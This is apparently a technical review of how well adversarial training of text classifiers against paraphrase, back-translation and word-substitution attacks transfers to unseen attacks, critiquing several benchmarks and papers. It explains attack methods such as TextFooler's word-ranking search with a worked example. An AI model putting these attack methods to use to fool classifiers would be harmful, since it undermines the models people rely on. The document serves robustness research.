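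Researchers had already encountered this problem with image classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that examples made to fool one model fool another only to the extent that the two models are similar, so withstanding them is weak evidence of robustness. The accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, was 75% in its original evaluation but fell below 10% under a stronger attack.

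A static set is still usable if the comparison includes an undefended model retrained with a new seed. In the experiment above, a defence would have had to beat 76% rather than 3.5%. This corrects the baseline but does not show how the defended model would fare against a direct attack.

Selection does not favour retrained models when a fixed set contains one paraphrase of every test sentence, whether or not the paraphrase fooled any model. Such a set measures how well a classifier handles ordinary rewording, but an attacker can generate many paraphrases of a sentence and send the one that works. If each paraphrase had a 15% chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 80% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since some sentences are hard to flip however often they are reworded, but a low success rate for single paraphrases does not show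 that a classifier can withstand a persistent attacker.

### A Bangla benchmark with a missing row

*destroR*, the benchmark for Bangla sentiment classifiers, comes close to the grid that a test of transfer requires. It fine-tunes five pretrained models on four datasets, applies three kinds of adversarial training, and runs five attacks. The paraphrase attack uses a version of the Bangla language model BanglaT5, and the back-translation attack uses two other versions to translate into English and back. The one-hot word swap uses a multilingual model to replace an important word. The other two attacks are TextFooler and BAE, which replaces words with ones that BERT predicts from the context.

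The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the twenty combinations of model and dataset.

| Trained on | Paraphrase | Back-translation | One-hot swap | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Paraphrases | 16.4 | 22.9 | 0.2 | 33.5 | 56.2 |
| Back-translations | 15.4 | 20.9 | 0.4 | 32.0 | 54.8 |
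| All attacks | 14.1 | 20.7 | 0.2 | 30.9 | 51.7 |

The researchers write that training on one attack also lowers the success of others, and infer that the attacks share patterns a model can learn to resist. Their table cannot support this, because every model in it has had adversarial training. After paraphrase training, BAE succeeded against about 56% of sentences. If its success rate on the undefended models was 70%, the training lowered it by about 14 points, but if that rate was 50%, the training made the models more vulnerable. The researchers acknowledge that their figures do not show a before-and-after reduction, and say a matched test of the undefended models is still under way.

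The transfer ratio depends just as much on the missing row for undefended models. Back-translation attacks succeed 22.9% of the time against paraphrase-trained models and 20.9% of the time against models trained on back-translation. If they succeeded 40% of the time against undefended models, the transfer ratio from paraphrases to back-translation would be 17.1/19.1, or 0.90. At 25%, the ratio would be 0.51, and at 22% it would be negative. For TextFooler and BAE, the ratio couldn't be calculated even with an undefended row, because the table has no model trained on either attack alone.

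The paper does contain some results for an undefended model, from a separate test of one BanglaBERT classifier. Paraphrases flipped about 13% of its correct answers, and back-translations flipped 14% to 18%. The adversarially trained BanglaBERT models did worse, averaging 16.3% for paraphrases and 23.4% for back-translations. These figures give no sign that the training helped, but they don't show that it did harm either, because the two tests used different classifiers and different mixtures of data, and the undefended model's test involved at most 344 sentences per attack.

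The one-hot swap is the clearest example of why the experiment needs results for undefended models. The attack succeeded 26% to 31% of the time in the separate test and at most 0.4% of the time against the adversarially trained models. On its own, the lower figure could mean that the defence was almost perfect or that the attack hardly worked in the larger experiment. The researchers suspect that the attack was weak, because its replacement words rarely changed a model's answer. Results for the undefended models would show which explanation is right.

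Another oddity is that back-translation training protects slightly better against the paraphrase attack than paraphrase training does, 15.4% against 16.4%. It also protects better against back-translation, TextFooler and BAE. One explanation is that back-translations are better training data in Bangla and their protection transfers fully to the paraphrase attack, which is plausible because versions of the same BanglaT5 model produce both the back-translations and the paraphrases. Another is that neither kind of training helped much and the gaps are noise. *destroR* used a single seed, so we cannot tell from its data which explanation is right. In Si and colleagues' results, changing the seed often moved accuracy under a fresh PWWS attack by 3 points or more. If it moved each of the twenty Bangla results by about 3 points, the difference between two averages would still vary by nearly 1 point,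 about as large as the gap on the paraphrase attack.

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in every column, and its 4.5-point lead over paraphrase training on BAE is harder to attribute to chance. That lead may still come from the amount of training rather than the mixture of attacks. The paper does not state how many examples each kind of training added, and a combined set would normally be larger than any of its parts. A control matched to the size of each training set would separate the two effects. In image models, Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several attacks at once gave less robustness than training on each attack separately, so a mixture may not always have an advantage.

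Comparisons between the columns are also unreliable because some attacks search more than others. The paraphrase and back-translation attacks rewrite each sentence once without checking the classifier's output, while TextFooler and BAE keep trying changes until one fools the classifier. The gap between BAE's 54.2% average and the paraphrase attack's 15.3% therefore reflects the amount of search as well as the kind of change. The researchers propose sampling several paraphrases and keeping the most damaging one, which would make the comparison fairer.

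A developer choosing among these Bangla models can learn more from the differences between models than from the differences between kinds of adversarial training. MuRIL, a model pretrained on Indian languages, was the hardest to fool with four of the five attacks and tied for hardest with the fifth. The BAE attack succeeded against MuRIL 40.2% of the time and against BanglishBERT 64.2% of the time. That 24-point difference is more than five times the largest difference between kinds of adversarial training. But without each model's accuracy on unaltered text, the developer can't tell how many answers it still gets right after an attack.

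### Attacks that change the right answer

All of these tests use the original label as the correct one for the altered text. If the alteration changes the correct label, the test counts a correct answer as a failure.

Hauser and colleagues produced the highest estimate of how often attacks break this assumption. They took 100 word replacements from each of four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack) and showed them to crowd workers, each in a short piece of text. The workers rated how well each replacement preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's averaged at least 5, "somewhat agree". Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every replacement was valid. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two replacements has about a 6% chance, and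 one with three has about a 1% chance. They estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning, based on how many words each attack usually changed.

That figure comes from multiplying the probabilities for single words as if they were independent, not from ratings of whole altered texts. Hauser and colleagues argue that this favors the attacks, since a reader is less likely to accept a sentence with several odd words than a sentence with one. Still, the standard is strict for a sentiment classifier, because a review can lose a shade of meaning and remain clearly negative.

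In a later, larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of reviews, some of them altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the intended sentiment to 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the originals. In a separate part of the questionnaire, participants compared other texts altered by the same attacks with their originals. They rated how well the meaning had survived at 2.11 out of 4 on average, where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 "almost". Both studies found that these attacks damage meaning, but most of the altered reviews kept their sentiment, which is the relevant measure for judging a sentiment classifier.

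Results varied widely around the average from attack to attack. People gave the intended label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, not far below the rate for the originals, and to 55.4% of BAE's, little better than guessing between two labels. The TextFooler figure is consistent with a check by Jin and colleagues, in which people's labels for the original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. BAE's figure is a reason to distrust the column with the highest figures in the *destroR* table. That experiment checked meaning only with an automatic similarity score, and the paper includes an example of a successful paraphrase attack that changed the meaning. BAE may behave differently in Bangla, but nobody has checked.

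Some of the errors occur because the attack picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS and found that 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the original word. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" but does not fit in a review that says "I highly recommend it". Other replacements reverse the sentiment. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an attack that changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic".

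Invalid attacks can distort some rows of the table more than others. Suppose an attack flips an undefended classifier's answer on 60 of 100 sentences, but in 20 of those the new words have changed the correct label, so the new answer is right. Paraphrase training fixes half of the 40 genuine failures and leaves the 20 correct answers alone, so the attack's measured success rate falls from 60% to 40%. Training on the attack itself also fixes half of the genuine failures, but it teaches the classifier to ignore the replaced words, so the classifier now gives the old, incorrect label to all 20 changed sentences. The measured success rate falls to 20%. The transfer ratio, which divides the drop from paraphrase training by the drop from training on the attack, is therefore 20/40, or 0.5. On the genuine failures alone it is 20/20, or 1, and the paraphrase-trained classifier is better overall because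 it also labels the 20 changed sentences correctly.

Measured transfer can also overstate real protection. For example, a classifier that has learned from faulty paraphrases to ignore "no" will seem to resist attacks that remove the word.

The remedy is to check a sample of the successful attacks in every cell of the table and recalculate the rates from the valid ones. Checking only the undefended model's failures would miss the problem, because an attack may make more extreme changes when milder ones fail against a defended model. Filtering can also be stricter for a test than for a training set, where discarding unusual but correct paraphrases narrows what the model learns. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a test of models that score robots' actions, discards a paraphrase if any of three language models flags a possible change of meaning.

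Automatic checks of paraphrases do not replace human ones. In Li and colleagues' robot experiment, a language model passed all 240 paraphrases, but an author judged that 78 of them changed the task. Excluding those 78 made little difference to the measured drop in performance from rewording, but the researchers could not have known this without the human check.

Stricter limits on an attack make a defence's small gains harder to measure. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original instead, its success rate against ordinary BERT on news articles fell from 85.0% to 24.9%. With the strictest similarity limits they tried, the rate was 7.5% for ordinary BERT and 4.5% after their word-swap training. They attacked 1,000 articles, so this 3-point difference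 has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is too wide for a precise transfer ratio. A defence with half the effect would be hard to tell from no defence. Cutting the margin to 1 point would take about 4,500 articles.

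## Paraphrases from the same generator and from unseen ones

A classifier trained on one generator's paraphrases may later encounter new paraphrases from that generator, a close relative of it, an unrelated language model or a person. If the classifier mainly learns patterns specific to the original generator, protection should weaken as the source becomes less similar to it. The relevant experiments differ in task, model and attack, so their figures are not directly comparable. None of them also trains a model on the unfamiliar paraphrases, so they don't provide a transfer ratio, and the gains can only be judged against models that had no paraphrase training.

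### The same generator

Iyyer and colleagues ran the closest test, using the same system to make both the training paraphrases and the attacks, once with SCPN and once with back-translation. Their classifiers were small recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. They used two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of film-review sentences with varied and often complicated grammar. SICK consists of pairs of short, simple sentences, and the classifier has to say how the two are related, for example whether the first implies the second. They paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair.

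For each held-out example, they tried ten SCPN templates or the ten most likely back-translations. An example counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong.

| Task | Generator for training and attack | Broken, ordinary training | Broken, paraphrase training | Accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
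| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% → 82.0% |

On SST, training on SCPN's paraphrases cut the broken rate by only a quarter, even though the attack used the same network and templates. On SICK it cut the rate by about two-fifths. Training on back-translations nearly halved the broken rate under back-translation attacks on SICK but had no effect on SST. Iyyer and colleagues suggest that it didn't help on SST because back-translation varies the grammar too little, but this can't fully explain the result, because the same system varied the grammar just as little on SICK, where training did help. Back-translation mostly swaps words, and swaps seen in training may recur more often in SICK's simple sentences than in SST's film reviews.

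The 10-point gain on SST is also hard to interpret. In the crowd workers' check, 77.1% of the successful SCPN attacks had kept their label, so about 32 of the original 41.8 points were genuine failures and about 10 were not. The researchers did not repeat the check after retraining, so it is unclear whether the classifier learned to handle real rewordings or to give the old label to sentences whose correct label had changed. There was also no matched control, although the augmented training set could be up to eleven times as large as the original.

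Iyyer and colleagues limit their claim to their own templates, but they expect that a larger set, chosen with the task in mind, would protect against freer rewording. They did not test this, nor did they test either retrained classifier on the other generator's paraphrases. The second test would have needed no new models, and it would have been informative because the two generators change sentences so differently. The generators are still related, since the back-translation system includes the Czech–English model that produced SCPN's training pairs.

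### The same generator with a new prompt

Unlike the SCPN experiment, the robot experiment by Li and colleagues has a matched control. It also has a set of paraphrases withheld from training. The controller, OpenVLA, takes a camera image and an instruction and returns movements for a robot arm. It isn't a text classifier, but in this benchmark the instruction specifies which of ten tasks to perform, so like a classifier it has to map many wordings to a few correct answers.

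The released controller had been trained on one fixed instruction per task. Li and colleagues trained it further on 210 paraphrases, 21 per task. The paraphrases withheld from training were more conversational, with polite phrases and filler openings. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its task.

| Controller | Original instruction | Paraphrases of the kind used in training | Withheld paraphrases |
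|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Matched control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Paraphrase training beat the control by 33 points on the kinds of paraphrase used in training and by 27 points on the withheld kinds. A second training run gave similar results. The small loss on the original instruction also appears in the control, so it probably comes from the further training rather than the paraphrases.

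A controller could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction. To test for this, Li and colleagues gave the controller the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still completed the task that belonged to the scene. It did so in 2.4% of attempts before paraphrase training and 2.8% afterwards, so it was still following instructions. The developer of a sentiment classifier could run a similar check by adding or removing a "not" and seeing whether the answer changes when it should.

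However, the same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote both the withheld paraphrases and the others, with only the prompt changed. A related model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked them all. The withheld set was the furthest from the original instructions by an automatic similarity measure, but it was easier for the untrained controller, which lost 28 points on it compared with 38 on the other paraphrases. Adding "could you" to a request may lower its similarity score without making it much harder to follow. Li and colleagues did not collect instructions written by people, which they say would make a stronger test.

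The controller also had more room to improve than a sentiment classifier, which has already seen thousands of differently worded reviews. The controller had learned only one wording per task, so almost any variety was new to it. Rewording clearly hurt a stronger controller, OpenVLA-OFT, on just one group of tasks, where it lost only 10 points. On those tasks, paraphrase training beat the control by 9.6 points on familiar kinds of paraphrase and by 4.8 points on withheld ones. Perhaps half the benefit carried over, but the 95% interval for the 4.8-point gain runs from 0.8 to 8.8, so the true share could be much smaller or nearly all of it.

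### A related generator

Huang and Chang trained classifiers on paraphrases from one syntax-controlled generator, SynPG, and attacked them with another, SCPN. SynPG rebuilds a sentence from its unordered words and a target syntax tree. Huang and colleagues repeated the test and added AMRPG, their own syntax-controlled generator, which works from a graph of the sentence's meaning. Both tests used four paraphrases per training example.

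The experiments used three tasks. SST-2 is the two-way sentiment version of SST. In MRPC, the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases of each other, and in RTE, whether one text implies another. All figures are percentages, and lower broken rates are better.

| Training data | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 broken | MRPC accuracy | MRPC broken | RTE accuracy | RTE broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
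| *Huang and Chang* | | | | | | |
| Originals only | 91.9 | 46.7 | 84.1 | 52.8 | 63.2 | 58.3 |
| With SynPG | 88.9 | 39.6 | 80.1 | 35.5 | 60.7 | 33.9 |
| *Huang and colleagues* | | | | | | |
| Originals only | 92.2 | 38.8 | 83.3 | 52.9 | 62.1 | 58.1 |
| With SynPG | 91.5 | 38.5 | 80.6 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 40.3 |
| With AMRPG | 91.6 | 36.7 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 58.8 | 39.3 |

Every paraphrase-trained classifier had a lower broken rate than its baseline but was less accurate on unaltered text. The reductions in broken rate were large for sentence pairs, up to 24 points on RTE. For sentiment, SynPG training lowered the broken rate by 7.1 points in the first paper but only 0.3 points in the second.

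One reason could be the weighting. Huang and colleagues gave each original sentence four times the weight of each paraphrase, so the originals and their paraphrases counted equally overall. Huang and Chang mention no such weighting, and without it the paraphrases would make up four-fifths of the training signal. That larger share would explain why Huang and Chang's classifier gained more robustness and lost more accuracy. But the undefended classifiers also differ, 46.7% against 38.8%, under what should be the same attack. That gap is larger than the benefit of paraphrase training in either paper, and neither reports repeated runs.

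Some of the AMRPG-trained classifier's apparent robustness on RTE could come from a stronger preference for one answer. Both papers define the broken rate by whether a prediction changes, and a classifier that gives almost every input the same answer rarely changes its prediction. RTE is a two-way task, and this classifier was right only 58.8% of the time, not far above guessing. A count of how often each classifier chose each label would settle this, but neither paper reports one. The MRPC result is better evidence of a gain because accuracy there stayed above 80%.

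Adversarial training also helped less on sentiment than on sentence pairs in the SCPN experiment, where the broken rate fell by a quarter on SST and by 41% on SICK. Lost meaning, which makes a paraphrase impossible to classify correctly if it drops the decisive word of a review, doesn't explain the difference. Successful SCPN attacks kept their label about equally often on the two tasks, 77.1% of the time on SST and 77.7% on SICK.

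How different SynPG and AMRPG are from SCPN matters more for transfer than the size of these gains. All three learned from ParaNMT-50M, a collection of paraphrase pairs made by translating Czech texts. SCPN used the pairs, while SynPG and AMRPG used only the English reference sentences, about 20 million of them. All three also describe sentence structure with the same kind of tree, and users can steer them with the same kind of template.

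The training and attack templates probably overlap too. Huang and colleagues trained on paraphrases with four structures: a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, a verb phrase alone, a noun phrase alone, and a fragment containing a subordinate clause. To attack the SST-2 and RTE classifiers, they used the first five templates in SCPN's published program, and for MRPC they used the first three. They describe their training templates as common, and Iyyer and colleagues chose SCPN's templates because they were the most frequent in ParaNMT-50M. If the training templates are also the first four in the program, the attack on MRPC used no new structures, and the attacks on SST-2 and RTE each used one.

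These results show that a classifier can learn to handle certain sentence structures from one network's paraphrases and keep some of that ability when another network produces them. The classifier therefore learned more than the quirks of the generator that made its training paraphrases. The results don't show how well it would handle paraphrases from a generator that changes sentences in a different way.

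AMRPG did better than SynPG on all three tasks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to AMRPG's better paraphrases, which is plausible because SynPG sometimes swaps subject and object. But with one reported run per classifier, the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### Unfamiliar language models

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested training across several language models on factual question answering. Hallucination-R1 is a paraphrase generator built from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but led another model to answer wrongly. They then used it to reword questions from the training part of the SimpleQuestions dataset, and fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to give the correct answers.

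For the test, four generators each wrote eight paraphrases of every question, and the researchers discarded any that changed its meaning. They report robust accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers all its remaining paraphrases correctly. PopQA is a second set of factual questions that was not used in training.

| Generator of test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before → after | Gain | PopQA, before → after | Gain |
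|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 (used in training) | 6.1% → 16.9% | 10.9 | 3.8% → 8.1% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 12.6 | 6.1% → 10.6% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 12.4 | 7.9% → 11.1% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 8.3 | 9.2% → 12.9% | 3.6 |

The gains were about as large with the other generators as with Hallucination-R1, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the model did not merely adapt to Hallucination-R1's wording. The table fits that conclusion, but fine-tuning on the original SimpleQuestions questions alone might also have made the answers steadier, whichever generator reworded the test questions. In that case, the table would look much the same even if the paraphrases had contributed nothing. The researchers do not describe a control model fine-tuned only on the original questions.

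The model became more consistent, not simply better informed. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, the share of SimpleQuestions questions it could answer in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, while the share it answered in every wording tripled. Among the questions it could answer in at least one wording, the proportion it answered in all of them rose from about one in seven to about half. Paraphrase training is meant to have this effect, but fine-tuning could also have produced it by making the model's answers less varied in general. In the robot experiment, the matched control recovered little of the loss from rewording, which suggests that extra training alone is often not enough, but that result may not hold for question answering because the robot experiment used a different kind of model.

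The three unfamiliar generators also differ in how unfamiliar they are. Qwen2.5-32B belongs to the same family as the model behind Hallucination-R1. Qwen3-8B is the model under test, before fine-tuning, and it tends to write near-copies. In a separate comparison on a third set of questions, only 5% of its paraphrases met the researchers' threshold for high diversity, compared with 80% of Hallucination-R1's. DeepSeek-V3 comes from another developer and is the best test of the three. It wrote none of the paraphrases used to train Hallucination-R1, but it influenced which ones earned a reward by judging their meaning and answers.

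In the researchers' comparison of generators, every model received the same prompt, which recommended changes such as the passive voice, nested clauses and formal language. This may have made the models' paraphrases more alike than they would have been with different prompts. A developer who wants to test a classifier on a new generator should therefore change the prompt as well as the model.

### A detector tested on an unseen paraphraser

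The clearest test of an unseen generator comes from research on detecting machine-written text. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort texts into four classes by how much AI had contributed: nothing, a small part, a large part or everything. Either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the AI text. The texts were news articles, five-sentence stories and introductions to computer science papers.

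For adversarial training, Zhao and colleagues added paraphrases made by DIPPER, a 2023 paraphrasing model, to the training data and kept the original labels. They then tested the classifier on more DIPPER paraphrases and on paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which they had not used in training. GPT-5.1 comes from a different developer than DIPPER, and they gave it its own prompt. However, it comes from the same company as GPT-4o, which wrote the AI text in half of the experiments.

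The published accuracy figures for DIPPER cover a mixture of paraphrased and unaltered texts. The percentages fit mixtures of 359 unaltered and 270 paraphrased texts for news and stories, and of 199 and 150 for paper introductions. The third column gives the accuracy on the paraphrased texts alone, calculated from these numbers. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with DIPPER paraphrases in training.

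| Type of text and AI writer | Unaltered texts | DIPPER paraphrases (calculated) | GPT-5.1 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4o | 98.1% → 98.6% | 48.9% → 89.6% | 62.1% → 86.9% |
| News, Claude | 97.5% → 96.9% | 28.5% → 92.2% | 49.0% → 81.3% |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 96.7% → 94.2% | 74.4% → 92.2% | 63.2% → 65.2% |
| Stories, Claude | 99.7% → 98.9% | 74.1% → 93.7% | 74.4% → 81.9% |
| Introductions, GPT-4o | 72.9% → 60.8% | 35.3% → 62.7% | 75.4% → 63.3% |
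| Introductions, Claude | 93.0% → 85.9% | 14.7% → 83.3% | 50.3% → 72.9% |

Training on DIPPER's paraphrases helped in all six cases when DIPPER also generated the test set, by an average of 40 points. On the GPT-5.1 test sets it helped in five of the six, by an average of 13 points over all six. This average slightly understates the gain on GPT-5.1's paraphrases, because about a quarter of the texts in those test sets seem to be unaltered human writing, where there was less room to improve. If the whole improvement came from the paraphrased texts, the average gain on them would be about 17 points, still less than half the gain on DIPPER's.

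The average hides large differences between types of text. For news articles, the protection carried over well. For stories with GPT-4o's writing, training raised accuracy by 18 points on DIPPER's paraphrases but by only 2 on GPT-5.1's, and the classifier still misclassified a third of the GPT-5.1 test set. For introductions with GPT-4o's writing, training raised accuracy by 27 points on DIPPER's paraphrases but lowered it by 12 on both the unaltered texts and the GPT-5.1 set. Testing only on DIPPER's paraphrases would have made the training look successful in every case. The introductions come from only 204 papers, so their exact figures are uncertain, but a 12-point fall on two test sets is still a serious warning.

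A second pass through the same paraphraser was a much easier test than a pass through a different one. On news articles that DIPPER had rewritten twice, adversarial training raised accuracy from 42% to 90% for GPT-4o's writing and from 21% to 89% for Claude's, by the same calculation. The classifier was trained only on single rewrites but handled double ones almost as well. Adding double rewrites to the training set brought no further gain.

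The classifier also seems to have learned DIPPER's style quickly. On the mixed news test with GPT-4o's writing, a quarter of the available paraphrases gave more than three-quarters of the improvement from the full set. Zhao and colleagues found that DIPPER's paraphrases formed separate groups in the classifier's internal representations, which they attribute to regularities in DIPPER's style. Because they had paraphrased only texts that involved AI, the classifier could use those regularities as evidence that a text was not purely human. A sentiment classifier would not have this shortcut if its training set contained paraphrases of both positive and negative reviews.

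That shortcut can't explain the whole gain against GPT-5.1. On news articles containing GPT-4o's writing, much of the gain came from distinguishing small AI contributions from large ones, which the shortcut couldn't do because DIPPER had rewritten texts of both kinds. The F1 score, which combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, rose from 0 to 0.79 for the "large part" class and from 0.48 to 0.71 for the "small part" class. The classifier must therefore have learned something that also applied to GPT-5.1's paraphrases.

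But the training could lower accuracy on unparaphrased texts from an unfamiliar AI writer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on one AI writer's texts and tested it on the other's, adding DIPPER paraphrases to the training data lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points in three of the four news and story comparisons and raised it by about 1 point in the fourth.

These results apply only loosely to sentiment. The detector classifies texts by how they were produced, and paraphrasing damages the evidence it needs. Sentiment depends more on meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps, so a sentiment classifier should be more robust to paraphrases even before adversarial training. That training may then transfer better, or there may be less room for improvement. The detector study also had no matched control for the extra training data. It used only one GPT-5.1 paraphrase per text, so it doesn't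 show how well the classifier would perform against an attacker who tried several.

### Attacks written by people

Attacks written by people differ even more from a generator's paraphrases, because people can change the topic, argument or tone and don't have to start from an existing sentence. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Break It, Imitate It, Fix It*, trained generative models to imitate existing human-written attacks, then used the imitations for adversarial training. They wanted to know whether this would protect a classifier against later human attacks better than training on the human-written attacks alone.

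Adversarial training improved performance on unseen attacks, by an amount that varied with the task. An earlier version of the paper, *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), reports an 11% improvement in accuracy on unseen attacks in ANLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For hate speech, Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on attacks from the current round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on attacks from a future round.

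Training on imitations of real attackers' examples improved robustness to future hate-speech attacks only a quarter as much as it did to current ones. New attackers, or the same attackers facing a new model, evidently wrote something different. Training on attacks from methods that had not learned from human examples made the classifier less robust to human attacks.

That is not direct evidence about paraphrase training, because the human attacks were new texts, not rewordings of texts the classifier already handled. No experiment in this section tested a paraphrase-trained model on human-written paraphrases. That test would be the natural next step for a classifier whose users write their own messages.

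*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* also compares common measures of attack quality with how much each generator's output helped classifiers resist later attacks. A generator's output could resemble the real attacks more closely, contain fewer labelling errors or fool the classifier more often, and still be no better as training data. Developers often use such measures to choose between paraphrasers because they are quick to compute. It is more reliable to train a separate classifier on each paraphraser's output and compare the classifiers on attacks that none of the paraphrasers produced.

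## Word-substitution attacks

In the tests on unseen generators, attackers tried at most ten rewordings of each text. A word-substitution attack makes one change, checks the classifier's output, and uses it to choose the next change. A classifier can therefore correctly label almost every paraphrase that a paraphraser is likely to write and still fail on a wording that the search finds.

### How the search finds worst cases

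TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks each word by deleting it and measuring how far the correct label's score drops. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score. It then skips very common words on a fixed list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. In the film review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", this leaves "pleasure", "watching", "child" and "suffer" as candidates for replacement. The word "no" is on the list, so the negation stays.

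Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.80 and "suffer" matters most to that prediction (these numbers are invented). No near-synonym of "suffer" changes the label, but "endure" lowers the probability to 0.58, so TextFooler keeps it and then replaces "pleasure" with "delight". This lowers the probability to 0.46, and the classifier now labels "there is no delight in watching a child endure" as positive. If several replacements had changed the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to the original.

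TextFooler's search takes far fewer queries than testing every combination of substitutions. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text with *N* replaceable words and *M* candidates for each has (*M* + 1)^*N* − 1 altered versions. Four words with fifty candidates each give about 6.8 million versions. TextFooler needs at most 210 queries for this sentence: one for the original, nine for the deletions and fifty for each of the four words.

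A paraphraser that never queries the classifier gets no feedback on which paraphrases fool it. If one paraphrase in a thousand fools the classifier, ten chosen at random have only about a 1% chance of including one that works.

Jin and colleagues measured how much the choice of words matters by having TextFooler replace randomly chosen words. It replaced the same share of words as in the full attack and still tested synonyms on the classifier. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and to 80.8% on news articles, compared with 12.5%. So most of the damage comes from finding the few words the classifier depends on, which a paraphraser changes only by chance.

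### A transfer table from product reviews

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a small version of the grid needed to test transfer. The paper's generator rewrites a product review as a review of a different kind of product. It is first trained to copy reviews, then trained with a product-category classifier to move a review into another category. To attack a sentiment classifier, the generator tries every other category and keeps the rewrite on which the sentiment classifier does worst. For example, it turned a positive review of a knife into a review of a phone case, which the sentiment classifier labelled negative.

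The researchers compared CAT-Gen with TextFooler and NL-adv. NL-adv, an attack from 2018, replaces single words like TextFooler but searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its most promising attempts. The target was WordCNN, a small convolutional network designed in 2014, trained on 160,000 short Amazon reviews. For each attack, the researchers collected altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, kept 1,000 for testing and added others to the training data. The table gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

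| Training data | Unaltered reviews | TextFooler attacks | NL-adv attacks | CAT-Gen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 91.9 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| With TextFooler examples | 92.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| With NL-adv examples | 92.2 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 51.2 |
| With CAT-Gen examples | 92.4 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 92.5 |

Training on CAT-Gen's rewrites raised accuracy on other CAT-Gen rewrites by 43 points but barely changed accuracy against the two word-level attacks. The transfer ratio for TextFooler is (84.4 − 84.7) / (89.5 − 84.7), or −0.06. For NL-adv, it is 0.5/11.7, or 0.04. The next table gives all six ratios.

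| Trained on | Against TextFooler | Against NL-adv | Against CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | – | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| NL-adv | 0.35 | – | 0.04 |
| CAT-Gen | −0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Training on either of the two word-level attacks, TextFooler and NL-adv, protects fairly well against the other but doesn't help much against CAT-Gen. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) notes that TextFooler and NL-adv take their replacements from the same set of word vectors, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. This is a likely reason for the mutual protection, since training on either attack shows the classifier many of the replacements that the other will use.

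Wang and colleagues correctly write that CAT-Gen training "maintains high accuracy on baseline attacks", but accuracy on those attacks was just as high without it.

The baseline is sound because the classifier in the first row is a retrained copy, not the original that the attacks had fooled. But that copy already handled about five in six of the word-level attacks, which left little room to improve. The drop of 0.3 points against TextFooler and the gain of 0.5 points against NL-adv are both effectively zero, amounting to three and five reviews out of 1,000. The ratio of 0.35 for NL-adv is also rough, because TextFooler training gained only 48 reviews against TextFooler itself.

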